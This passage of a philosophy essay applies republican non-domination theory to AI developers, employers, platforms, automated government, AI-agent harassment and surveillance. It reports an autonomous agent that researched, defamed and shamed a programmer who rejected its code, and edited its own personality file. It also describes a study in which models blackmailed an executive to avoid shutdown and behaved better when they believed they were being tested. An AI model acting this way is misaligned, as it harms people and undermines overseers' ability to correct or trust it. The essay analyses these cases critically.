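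However, List accepts that some simpler systems are best seen as advanced tools whose power belongs to someone else, so his argument doesn't imply that every program can dominate.

### The developer

That somebody might be the developer. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, studies AI in sectors that people cannot do without, such as health care, finance, the courts and public administration, and argues that developers dominate the people their systems affect in three ways:

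1. **Decision-making power:** Developers make the choices that shape a system, such as which errors are acceptable, and the people who live with the results do not.
2. **Technical limits:** Often nobody can explain exactly how a system reached its output, which makes it hard to contest a decision or to find out who is to blame for it.
3. **Social structures:** Existing laws and markets strengthen developers and leave other people with few means of challenging them.

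Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, explains this power with Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of dependence. If you need something done that only someone else can do, you depend on them, which gives them power over you. A loan applicant needs an approval that only the bank can give, and the bank relies on a system that other people designed, so she depends on both the bank and the designers. Managers, programmers and expert advisers have this power collectively, and no single programmer has it alone. Following Lovett, Maas adds that the domination is worse if there is only one bank or if nobody has to answer for the system's output.

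Maas doubts that explanations would solve the problem. A dictator could explain exactly when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects without making them any more able to stop him. Inviting the public to help design a system does not solve it either if the developer chooses whom to invite and which suggestions to accept. The preamble to the EU's AI Act leaves much of this choice to deployers, who "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess a high-risk system. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) calls for "participation teeth", legal powers that force developers to take people's views into account. The dissertation suggests that the law should require each project to have an independent person who advises on whom to consult and checks what the developers do with the answers.

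These are good remedies for a real power, but Maas's account attributes too much power to developers. Having shaped a system in the past is different from having power over people now. A company that sold a hospital a fixed diagnostic program and kept no access to it may have influenced every patient's care, but it can no longer interfere with any of them at will, as it could if it were able to change the program overnight. Contributors to open-source software are even less like dominators, since many of them belong to no organised group that could decide to interfere.

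Opacity makes power harder to check, but it can also make power harder to use. Maas recalls a system for predicting health-care needs that consistently gave black patients scores that were too low, so they missed out on care. If nobody knew this, nobody had the power to deny them care in this way at will. The developers did know that they could shape patients' scores in general, and may have dominated patients for that reason, but that complaint would have been just as strong if the scores had been fair. The injustice of the scores is a separate complaint. The term "domination" fits much better once someone who could correct the scores learns of the error and is free to ignore it.

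### The employer and the platform

For workers, the organisation that uses the system usually matters more than the one that built it. *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* warns that AI gives employers new forms of control over their workers and so makes new forms of domination possible.

A hypothetical warehouse has six hundred workers who fetch goods from the shelves. Twenty supervisors used to oversee thirty workers each, and could give their favourites the easy aisles. The firm then installs software that tells each worker what to fetch, times every trip, and cuts the shifts of anyone in the slowest tenth for three weeks running. Workers no longer have to please a supervisor, which is a real gain. But the operations manager who chose these numbers can change three weeks to one whenever she likes, putting all six hundred at greater risk of losing shifts without meeting any of them. A delivery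 firm has the same kind of power if its app assigns the jobs and the firm can close a courier's account without giving a reason.

Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives three measures for comparing the old arrangement with the new one: a power's degree (its strength), its scope (the range of choices it covers) and its concentration (how many people are under it). In the warehouse, the degree increases because the penalty becomes almost certain, and the scope increases because the software times pauses that no supervisor would have noticed. The concentration increases because one manager now has power that used to be divided among twenty supervisors.

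Lazar's example of concentrated power is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. But the head of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could influence thousands of these decisions by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

Lazar thinks people must use power for good ends, in the right way, and with the authority to do so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed their phones' contact-tracing system to protect privacy in a way that prevented it from supporting human contact tracers. This may have been the right balance, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to democratic public health authorities, not the companies. Anyone who accepts the control account can agree with this objection.

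On social media, the developer and the deployer are usually the same company. Hamilton argues that these companies and their algorithms can influence what people do and think without being accountable to them. A recommendation algorithm pursues a goal, such as keeping people on the site, across many kinds of users, but Hamilton's evidence mostly concerns the executives who choose that goal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, for instance, that Mark Zuckerberg rejected proposals to limit the spread of inflammatory posts because he feared the limits would hurt Facebook's profits. It is more accurate to say that the company dominates users through the algorithm.

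Hamilton's examples vary in strength. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master, but the precaution takes almost no effort, and a ruined surprise is not the loss of a basic liberty. Another example, an experiment on Facebook's News Feed, is more troubling. Researchers made people's feeds more positive or more negative, and their own posts then changed in the same direction.

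Hamilton points out that users can avoid Google's data collection only by giving up most of the internet, even for work. Some companies now offer a "Not Interested" button or let users ask apps not to track them. These controls help, but if a company can withdraw them whenever it likes, they are a form of self-restraint on its part.

Hamilton also acknowledges that recent research has dispelled some fears about social media algorithms, but replies that the power to influence people compromises their freedom whether or not anyone is using it. This is correct only if the power exists. Research showing that a platform's present algorithm changes few minds does not show how many the company could change if it tried. But if no version of the algorithm could change many minds, users would have much less to complain about. To find out whether one could, researchers need experiments that deliberately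 alter what people see.

### The system itself

Under Lazar's rough test, an AI system very likely has power of its own over someone if it can substantially affect them, it could do otherwise, and no other agent has effective control over it. A program that follows preset rules fails this test. A system may pass if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates too fast, or on too large a scale, for its makers and users to control. Lazar adds that a system need not be conscious or a moral agent to have power, and he regards conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that have it.

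Miller's failed candidacy suggests that the line between an AI system and the people behind it is less clear. Lazar says that companies use their models to govern users, for instance by having a model refuse certain requests. But a company can control a model's general behaviour without supervising what it tells each user.

An AI system and its owner can both have power over the same person, although Lazar's condition about control makes it seem that only one of them can. When a steward ran an estate for an absent landowner, the tenants could be at the mercy of both men, even though the landowner could dismiss the steward. A landlord who checks his AI agent's work once a year puts his tenants in a similar position. The following table applies this to different versions of the warehouse.

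| How the firm decides whose shifts to cut | Who dominates the workers |
|---|---|
| Software applies rules that the firm alone can change | The firm |
| The company that supplies the software can also change the rules remotely | The firm and the supplier |
| An AI agent makes recommendations, and a manager examines each one properly | The firm |
| An AI agent decides, and nobody looks at its decisions for months | The firm and the AI agent |
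| An AI agent decides, and the firm can no longer correct it or switch it off | The AI agent |
| Workers share equally in making the rules and can quickly reverse a bad decision | Nobody, as long as these checks work |

An AI agent acts at will, in the sense that matters for domination, if the outcome depends on its own goals and judgement and nothing outside it can stop it. This holds even if its training determined what it wants. Upbringing and circumstances shape what people want too, and nobody thinks this stops a master from dominating a slave.

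Calling the system a dominator doesn't excuse the people behind it. List holds that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. A firm that lets an AI agent cut shifts unsupervised has put its workers under a power that the firm could have checked, so they have a complaint against the firm. Calling the system a dominator is also useful when nobody knows who operates it, as may happen when an agent harasses someone.

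### Power that nobody holds

Some republicans deny that domination always needs a dominator. Gädeke, who ties domination to structural inequality, gives the example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. As Maas explains it, the mugger could overpower anyone there, but the police would take an attack on a man seriously and might ignore an attack on a woman. On Gädeke's view, the mugger therefore dominates only women. Even when no mugger is around, a woman still suffers what Gädeke calls systemic domination. Pettit disagrees about the men, because he thinks someone with little general power can still dominate you by seizing an opportunity, as a mugger does.

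Maas applies Gädeke's idea to a system that helped Dutch officials allocate childcare benefits. It was more likely to flag people of non-Dutch nationality as fraud risks, so on Gädeke's approach it apparently dominated immigrants but not native Dutch parents. Maas thinks this approach leaves out too many people, since products such as ChatGPT can disrupt the work of teachers and scriptwriters who belong to no oppressed group. She traces the problem to an economic order in which companies release new technology before governments regulate it. She argues that under this order "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in a digital society, including people no current product affects.

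Pettit's distinction between existing and possible powers implies, though, that a company that does not exist yet dominates nobody, and that weak regulation creates only a risk of future domination. An existing company that could release a harmful system tomorrow may already dominate people.

Republican theorists usually reply to structural theories that structures enable domination but do not dominate. Lazar takes a similar view of power. He thinks agents always exercise it in the end, though social structures often determine which agents have it. American law and policing, for example, give white Americans power over black Americans. A powerful agent can also change the structures. In *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, Hoeksema argues that digital platforms have arbitrary power over their users both directly and through their influence on the social, economic and technological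 structures of the digital world.

This reply is harder to accept when a structure causes serious harm that no agent could cause alone. Suppose six banks independently train their lending models on similar data, and all six models reject Amina because she has moved house too often, leaving her unable to borrow. Each bank controls only its own loans, and the banks have made no agreement that would turn them into a group agent. A structural theorist can say that the lending market dominates her. A republican who requires a dominator can say that each bank has more power over her than it otherwise would, because she gains nothing by going elsewhere. But on this view, her exclusion from all credit is not itself domination, because nobody has the power to impose it.

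The republican's description is more accurate, because nobody could lift Amina's exclusion on a whim or be flattered into lifting it. But she is as badly off as if the banks had conspired against her. Anyone who insists on a dominator must therefore accept that she has a serious complaint that is not about domination, and so give up the replacement claim. Requiring a dominator does still let us distinguish a market that needs better rules from a cartel that someone needs to break up.

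### Taking discretion away from officials

Automation may also protect people from domination. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that republicans have strong reasons to welcome systems that replace human discretion in applying the law. These range from simple cameras that ticket drivers who run red lights to more ambitious systems that decide on bail, detect tax fraud or rule on immigration cases.

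Their argument begins with a gap in the rule of law. Laws protect people from the whims of officials, but officials have to apply those laws. American police, for instance, may search people on "reasonable suspicion". Even if all citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard and could contest every search, it would still be vague, and the authorities would often defer to the officer's judgement. Pettit's control account requires equal influence and the right to contest decisions. He accepts official discretion only if, in addition, abuse is punishable, people have good reason by local standards to trust the officials, and the laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept.

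Sparks and Jayaram answer that these conditions are hard to meet, and that even when the conditions are met, someone whom the police search without her consent is still subject to an officer's will.

They argue that automation helps in three ways. A machine has no will, so it cannot dominate anyone. It applies its rules the same way to every case. And nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood.

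They take seriously the objection that a machine may only transmit the will of the people who built it. They reply that even then, general rules that officials fix in advance are better than case-by-case decisions, and they quote Lovett's argument that public rules reduce domination even when the powerful write them. They also think that automated government can meet Pettit's stricter standard if elected representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept. If bankers answered to nobody, their loan algorithm would meet none of these conditions and would simply serve the bankers. Hamilton regards their argument as compatible with his own because the platforms he criticises do not meet the conditions either.

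Sparks and Jayaram are right about red-light cameras. The law defines the offence precisely, a photograph shows whether it happened, and no officer can let off a friend. But where the law is vague, someone has to make it precise before a simple machine can apply it. Suppose a police force replaces "reasonable suspicion" with a risk score from 0 to 100 and searches every driver who scores above 70. If 2,000 drivers score above 70 and 5,000 score above 60, an official can subject another 3,000 people to searches by lowering the cut-off to 60. Previously she would have had to persuade hundreds of officers to be stricter. The score therefore leaves drivers more exposed to an official they will never meet, even as it protects them from the officer who stops them. The housing agency's software likewise bound the caseworkers but not the agency.

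The police force could avoid a crude cut-off by using a more capable system that weighs each situation as a good officer would. But that system would have to decide for itself what counts as reasonable, which brings discretion back. If it also pursued goals and made its own plans, it would be an agent. Sparks and Jayaram concede in a footnote that part of their argument would fail for highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a prospect they considered remote in 2022. AI agents have since made it much less remote. The better a system is at replacing an official's judgement, the less it protects people from discretion, so the case for automation is strongest for the simplest systems. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020) is therefore right that government by algorithm can both free people and enslave them.

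Appeals raise a similar problem. If citizens can appeal a machine's decision to a human judge, they are again subject to the judge's discretion. Sparks and Jayaram accept this and suggest that it may be a reason to automate appeals as well. Automating appeals would be unwise if the second system shared the first one's faults, because citizens would lose their best chance of exposing a mistake in the design.

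Sparks and Jayaram admit to some unease about being sentenced by a machine, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They think this is because people can normally judge those who judge them. A defendant can resent or blame a judge, who may feel the force of it. He can criticise a machine, but it makes little sense to blame one, and its designers can often say that they did not foresee his case. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether a free and equal society needs more than the ability to criticise. But republicans have their own reason to care about blame, because Pettit counts the prospect of being shunned among the things that can restrain the powerful. A caseworker who would be ashamed to face a family she had treated badly is under some outside pressure to treat it well. An agency that replaces her with software removes her discretion but also loses that check.

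## Harassment by AI agents

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on the character of a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The attack caused no injuries or measurable financial loss, and the agent later posted an apology. A test based on casualties or financial losses would give the incident little weight. It is a useful case for the non-domination test because the power behind the attack may have been large even though the loss was small.

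### The MJ Rathbun case

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, Shambaugh (2026) explains that poor code from AI tools had been overwhelming the project's volunteers, so they had required a human who understood the code to vouch for every contribution.

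The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model a personality and leave it to work by itself on their computers and the internet. It submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib for a task the project had reserved for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and testing the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from the task. He closed the agent's request as a matter of routine.

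The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". To write it, the agent had combed through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information about him, and made up other details. According to the post, he had rejected the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". In the comment with the link, quoted by the independent software developer Willison (2026), the agent told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

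Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* quotes a later post in which the agent said it was "de-escalating and apologizing" and would take more care to read projects' policies. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

The news site Ars Technica soon published a second false story about Shambaugh. Its report on the case attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had invented. The site retracted the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh could find nobody to hold to account for the agent, but he treats the Ars Technica case as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to be angry with and the publication had a reputation to protect.

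### How far a person directed it

Activity records from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, show the agent working day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. No one person could have typed all of this, but someone could have directed part of it. Shambaugh concedes that possibility in the Casualty Actuarial Society's interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, where he estimates that the attack took an hour or two.

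The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment, set up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. As written, one sentence of the denial says that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing.

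The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

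He puts the chance that the agent acted without instructions at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was posing as an agent at 5 per cent. The speed of the work supports the first explanation. So does the apology, since someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably have kept going. But outsiders can't check the operator's story or the file, and the only activity records come from GitHub. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but points out that it would also be trivial to make one do it. There was good reason for suspicion at the time, since Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, was full of people pretending to be agents, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes.

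Whether the software or its operator was the dominator depends partly on which explanation is true. Under any of them, the operator could have stopped the attacks and taken down the post. Instead, the agent kept running for six days after publishing it, and the operator never explained why.

### Interference, power and checks

Pettit's definition requires a power to interfere, and the agent clearly had some power to make Shambaugh's life worse. It is less obvious that it interfered with his choices. Had it warned him that it would attack him if he refused its code, it would have replaced the option of refusing with the option of refusing and being shamed in public. But it gave no warning, and used the post to punish him for a choice he had already made. He could still have reopened the request, though, and the post put pressure on him to do so. Other maintainers could also read the post,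 and they now knew that an agent might shame them in public if they refused its code.

The falsehoods in the post do not clearly fit the definition either. Pettit counts misleading a person about her own options as interference, but this post misled other people about Shambaugh. It could affect his options only through what those people did next. He worries that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his application, and that it might find the post and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. He would then lose an option, possibly without ever learning why.

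Turning down a stranger's code is hardly a basic liberty. Choosing whom to work with in a voluntary group has a better claim to be one, because Pettit counts freedom of association as a basic liberty. Being able to get work under one's own name also has a better claim. The lesson that research is "weaponizable" is evidence of awareness, since it states the agent's power about as explicitly as one could expect. But it came after the attack, and nobody knows whether it would have guided the agent's later behaviour.

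The agent faced very few effective checks. The instruction not to be an "asshole" was in a file that the agent could rewrite, so it was at best a form of self-restraint. The operator was an external check but had chosen not to monitor the agent. GitHub could have closed the account, but only after the damage was done. The companies that made the underlying models would have had difficulty noticing a problem, because the operator switched between several companies' models and none of the companies could see all of the agent's activity.

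Resigning from matplotlib that afternoon would not have helped Shambaugh, because the post would still have been online. His recourse was to respond publicly, and he was unusually well placed to do so. He had experimented with similar agents and recognised this one quickly. He had already removed his details from data brokers' files and frozen his credit records, and he had hours to spare that day to write his own account. He says his response worked "for now".

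He told the actuaries that he was "never fearful at all", because he knew there was no unhinged person behind the rant. So he could figuratively look the agent's operator in the eye. But the eyeball test depends on whether people in general have adequate protection, and most people do not have his skills or free time. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, he believes such an attack "would be effective today against the right person". He also saw signs that the attack on him had some effect on his reputation. About a quarter of the comments he came across sided with the agent, generally when the commenters had followed a link straight to its post. This is his own rough count of internet comments, but it suggests that the agent could influence readers.

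The welfare test can take account of much of this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records the case as a risk of reputational harm, and a risk to later victims is an expected loss of welfare. Shambaugh's warning that "the next thousand people won't be ready" is about that risk, so it doesn't depend on republican theory.

The two tests give different results for people whom no agent attacks. Suppose Nadia maintains a small library, and years ago she wrote about her drinking under a username that someone could trace to her. She has read about Shambaugh, so when an agent sends her mediocre code, she accepts it to avoid trouble. There is no incident to record, and the only loss of welfare is that her program runs slightly slower. But she has given way to a stranger's software out of justified fear. Researchers could look for this kind of deference by comparing how often maintainers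 refused agents' code before and after February 2026, and whether those who work under their real names became more compliant than those who use pseudonyms.

### Does a mugger dominate?

One attack by one agent may seem too brief to count as domination. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), Gädeke similarly denies that a mugger in a park dominates a victim whom the police would take seriously, because his power is episodic. He has it only because he was armed when the two happened to meet in a lonely place, and no law, custom or institution supports it. He seriously wrongs his victim, but society still regards him as no more than the victim's equal.

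Pettit thinks an opportunity to interfere unchecked is enough for domination. Nothing checks a mugger while he is pointing a gun at his victim, so he dominates the victim, even if only for a short time.

On Pettit's view, then, the agent may have dominated Shambaugh from the time it targeted him until it stopped posting, since it could have published another attack at any time. On Gädeke's view it probably did not, because it encountered him by chance, through a task he had written, and had no authority over him. It also failed to get its code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

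Pettit is more convincing about the mugging while it is happening, because it would be strange to tell the victim that he is free but unlucky. But Gädeke's question is the better guide to how much a case matters, because it is about what remains once the mugger has gone. In Shambaugh's case, many people can still run similar agents, and their victims would struggle to identify them. If the law and the platforms cannot reach these people, they can harass others with impunity, like muggers in a park that the police never visit.

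Although anybody can install OpenClaw, in practice people are not equally exposed to attack, so they are not in the position of the two gunslingers. Shambaugh works under his own name, and his employers and colleagues can look him up. The operator is anonymous and has no reputation at risk. An agent is most useful as a weapon to people who have hidden their identity, and teachers, doctors and local officials are among those most in danger because they cannot hide theirs.

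### Blackmail

Shambaugh asked, "What if I actually did have dirt on me that an AI could leverage?" Blackmail fits the republican definition much better than a published insult. The blackmailer makes the threat before the victim chooses, so the threat directly changes the victim's options. The blackmailer can also keep making demands until the secret is published. The victim is under this power as soon as someone who could exploit the secret discovers it, even if no demand ever comes.

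Researchers had already seen AI models attempt blackmail in simulations. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which each model managed the email of a fictional firm. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon. The researchers had closed off most of the less harmful ways for it to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

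Anthropic stressed that the scenario was contrived and that it knew of no such case in real use. The results are also harder to interpret because, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

These figures are now out of date. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never resort to blackmail in this evaluation. This is an improvement, though a model that recognises a famous test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The result is also little evidence of how open models behave when people remove the safeguards and run them on their own machines.

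A republican would in any case ask why the rate fell to zero. Training that makes a model unwilling to use what it finds in the executive's email relies on the model's self-restraint. A firm that stops the model from reading personal messages, or from sending anything without a colleague's approval, protects him even if the training fails.

### Cheap and repeated attacks

Blackmail used to take work. Somebody had to find a victim, dig up the secret and write a convincing letter, and most people's secrets were not worth the trouble. Shambaugh imagines a stranger demanding $10,000 in bitcoin to keep an affair quiet. If *c* is the cost of preparing one demand and *q* is the chance that the victim pays, the expected profit from each demand is

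*q* × $10,000 − *c*

With invented but reasonable costs, a human researcher who spends $600 worth of time on each victim and demands $10,000 makes money only if more than 6 in 100 pay. An agent that does the same work for $3 makes money if more than 3 in 10,000 pay. Threatening people who would almost certainly refuse then becomes profitable, as does threatening people who have done nothing wrong, since a few of them will pay to avoid a false accusation.

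The effort that harassment once took was an external check on harassers, though nobody had to design it. When harassment becomes easier, people lose that protection even before anyone attacks them, so the change matters on the non-domination test as well as the welfare test. Shambaugh points out that one person could once ruin only a few lives at a time, whereas the same person with a hundred agents could reach thousands. The hundred agents could also target one person every day for a year. Each insult would be minor, but together they could govern how she lived, like the nurses' petty decisions in the psychiatric ward.

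Evidence of harassment by AI agents is still thin. A reader of Shambaugh's blog commented that she had closed a social media page because a stalker had programmed 300 bots to insult her using her personal information. Nobody has verified this, and the bots may have been much simpler than MJ Rathbun. Hsu (2025), in *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising*, reports a better documented case, in which the activist Caitlin Roper received realistic pictures of herself hanging from a noose and on fire. However, people had made these images with AI, and no agent was pursuing her. Agents can also be a nuisance without being hostile. Willison recalls that in December 2025 a project called AI Village bothered well-known programmers with unsolicited "acts of kindness".

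In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common. The question suggests that such cases were not yet easy to find. They may be rare or hard to recognise, since a victim who receives a hundred abusive messages usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote them. Shambaugh's attacker was easy to identify as an agent because it presented itself as an AI.

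The small number of documented cases of harassment by AI agents should lower estimates of how much welfare people have lost so far, but it is weaker evidence about what operators are able to do. However, an agent that could publish ten thousand anonymous attacks would have little power over anyone's reputation if most readers learned to disregard such attacks.

### Who answers for an agent

A victim cannot sue an AI agent, which has no legal personality and no money. She has to find a person to sue and show that this person is responsible under laws written with human harassers in mind.

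Many of these laws depend on the harasser's intent. The American federal stalking statute, for instance, requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to put someone under surveillance for such a purpose. An operator who told an agent to fix bugs and then ignored it therefore has a strong defence. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which covers England and Wales, is broader because it also applies to people who ought to have known that their conduct amounted to harassment. Both statutes require a course of conduct, so a single post would not be enough.

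Defamation law may offer a victim more. In the United States, a private person generally has to show only that the defendant was negligent about the truth, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Giving an agent a combative personality, a blog and no supervision seems plausibly negligent. A California law in force since January 2026 also prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of her case.

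A requirement of intent excuses careless operators and also gives malicious ones a way to escape liability. Someone who wants to intimidate a critic can give an agent a belligerent personality, point it at the critic's project and take care never to read what it writes. If it attacks her, he can truthfully say that he gave no such order. Republicans need the law to check people who would deliberately misuse their power, and in this case it fails to do so.

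In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, MJ Rathbun defended its operator by arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an operator can do little with an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. This is wrong, since an operator can turn the agent off. After Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, the account went inactive. The law often holds people liable for dangerous things in their charge without proof that they meant any harm. In many American states, for example, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. A similar rule for agents that can publish or send messages unsupervised would give operators a reason to check what their agents were doing.

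None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find the operator. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order a platform to hand over account details, but that takes money and time, and the details may be false. The state could set up a fund to compensate her, which might be enough on the welfare test if it made up for all her losses. But the fund would not restrain the operator, who could attack her again and leave the fund to pay for the harm.

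Shambaugh therefore calls for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners, hold operators liable and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. Tracing is the most important of these for non-domination, because the other legal checks depend on it. But it also creates a power that could be used to unmask people with good reasons to publish anonymously, such as a whistleblower who used an agent to post her evidence. If officials could search a register of owners whenever they liked, tracing would help protect people from anonymous operators but leave them more exposed to the state. A court should have to approve each search, on evidence that the agent has wronged somebody.

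## Surveillance

A register of AI agents' owners would contain very little about most people. Suppose an intelligence agency instead copies every message, purchase and phone location in the country and keeps the copies indefinitely. Nobody outside the agency knows about the archive. The agency never arrests, threatens or embarrasses anyone because of what is in it, and never will.

This silent watcher does little harm by the welfare test, because nobody suffers or loses money. Some preference theories would count a loss for people who don't want to be watched, but it is hard to call the loss grave when their lives go on exactly as before. A real archive would also create a risk of future harm, because it can outlast the good intentions of the people who compiled it. Dutch officials recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative purposes, and after the 1940 invasion the German occupiers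 used those records to find Jews. Republicans would also call that danger a risk rather than domination, since the occupiers had no power over the Dutch when the officials compiled the records. Their distinctive complaint is about the agency that has the archive now.

### From information to power

In *A republican account of the value of privacy* (2015), the legal scholar Andrew Roberts distinguishes three situations in which a person has lost privacy. She may suffer interference because of what others have learned about her. She may know of the loss but suffer no interference. Or she may neither know of it nor suffer any interference, as with the silent watcher. Roberts thinks domination can explain what is wrong in all three, because a loss of privacy can bring a person under somebody else's power.

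The argument assumes that having information about people gives someone power over them, but this is true only if the holder can use the information. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, points out that there would be little left to debate if companies and governments sent all our data to a distant galaxy where nobody could ever use it to govern us.

Surveillance often provides the information someone needs to gain power over another person. A blackmailer needs a secret. A tax inspector can already fine people but needs evidence, and if he can read everything they have written, he can find some small offence by almost anyone he dislikes. A company that can tell when a gambler is lonely can send him an offer at that moment. People who can't use the information themselves may be able to pass it on to someone who can.

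An intelligence agency can usually interfere in people's lives, or ask the police to do it, so whether it dominates them depends on what checks it faces. Where the law requires a warrant, officers must persuade a judge, who acts as an external check, before they read someone's messages. If the messages are already in the agency's archive, an officer only has to type a name. The agency may have a rule against casual searches, but it wrote the rule and can change it. Collecting everything in advance removes the external check, so the agency dominates people even if nobody has yet taken advantage of its absence.

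In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers, including data from phones in the United States, and did not believe it needed a warrant to search the data. Staff needed permission from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and leaders, who had granted it five times in two and a half years. The small number of searches is reassuring on the welfare test, but on the non-domination test it matters more that everyone who could refuse permission worked for the agency.

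In 2015, Congress restored a check on the National Security Agency (NSA) without destroying any data. It ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, left the records with the phone companies, and required the agency to get a court's approval to search them. A hacker or a dishonest phone company could still do as much damage as before, but the NSA could no longer search the records at will.

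On the control account, a court's approval is not enough if citizens have no say in the rules the court applies. Roberts (2019) argues in *Privacy in the Republic* that people can be sure of their privacy only if they help set the rules that affect it. Surveillance under such rules would then carry out their collective will.

Some republicans go further, arguing that a state's likely capacity for mass surveillance is enough to dominate its citizens, whether or not the state uses it (*How to be free when the state is watching*, 2025). This is plausible if officials could start the surveillance tomorrow. But if they would first need a new law and years of construction, citizens face only a risk of domination under Pettit's distinction between existing and possible powers.

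Hoye and Monaghan (2018), in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, think that the traditional republican remedies are no longer adequate for surveillance. In a passage that Danaher quotes, they argue that indiscriminate state surveillance is dominating in itself because it makes all citizens ingratiate themselves with the state. But people don't ingratiate themselves with a watcher they have never heard of, so ingratiation cannot be what makes secret surveillance objectionable. Hoye and Monaghan also call the power of surveillance "functionally agentless", because so many organisations watch, in such tangled and secret ways, that no single one seems to matter. Danaher is right to be unconvinced, because if twenty agencies can search the same archive at will, each of them dominates people.

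Hoye and Monaghan make a stronger point about competition between institutions. Republican theorists often rely on institutions to keep one another in check, but when surveillance is easy, a rival institution may become another watcher. Hoye and Monaghan therefore want stronger privacy protection and a dedicated "surveillance antipower", meaning a power people can use to resist being watched.

The republican account does not cover everything people value in privacy. Suppose a dying man who can no longer speak or write watches through a window as a stranger undresses. He can't use what he sees against her, so he doesn't dominate her, and if she never finds out, she is no worse off on most theories of welfare. Most people would still say he should look away.

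### The right to sue

American federal courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to target. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court turned them away because their fear depended on a chain of guesses:

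1. The government would target their contacts.
2. It would do so under this law and not another.
3. The special surveillance court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those intercepted.

Some of the plaintiffs had already spent money to avoid interception, for instance by flying abroad to talk in person. The Court held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

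Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked documents about its programmes, including a court order requiring a phone company to hand over its customers' call records. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the American Civil Liberties Union to challenge that programme, because the order showed that the government had collected the group's records. Americans could therefore challenge the surveillance in court only after someone had leaked proof of it, and surveillance that stays secret is safe from such challenges. For a republican this is backwards, since secrecy makes the power harder to check.

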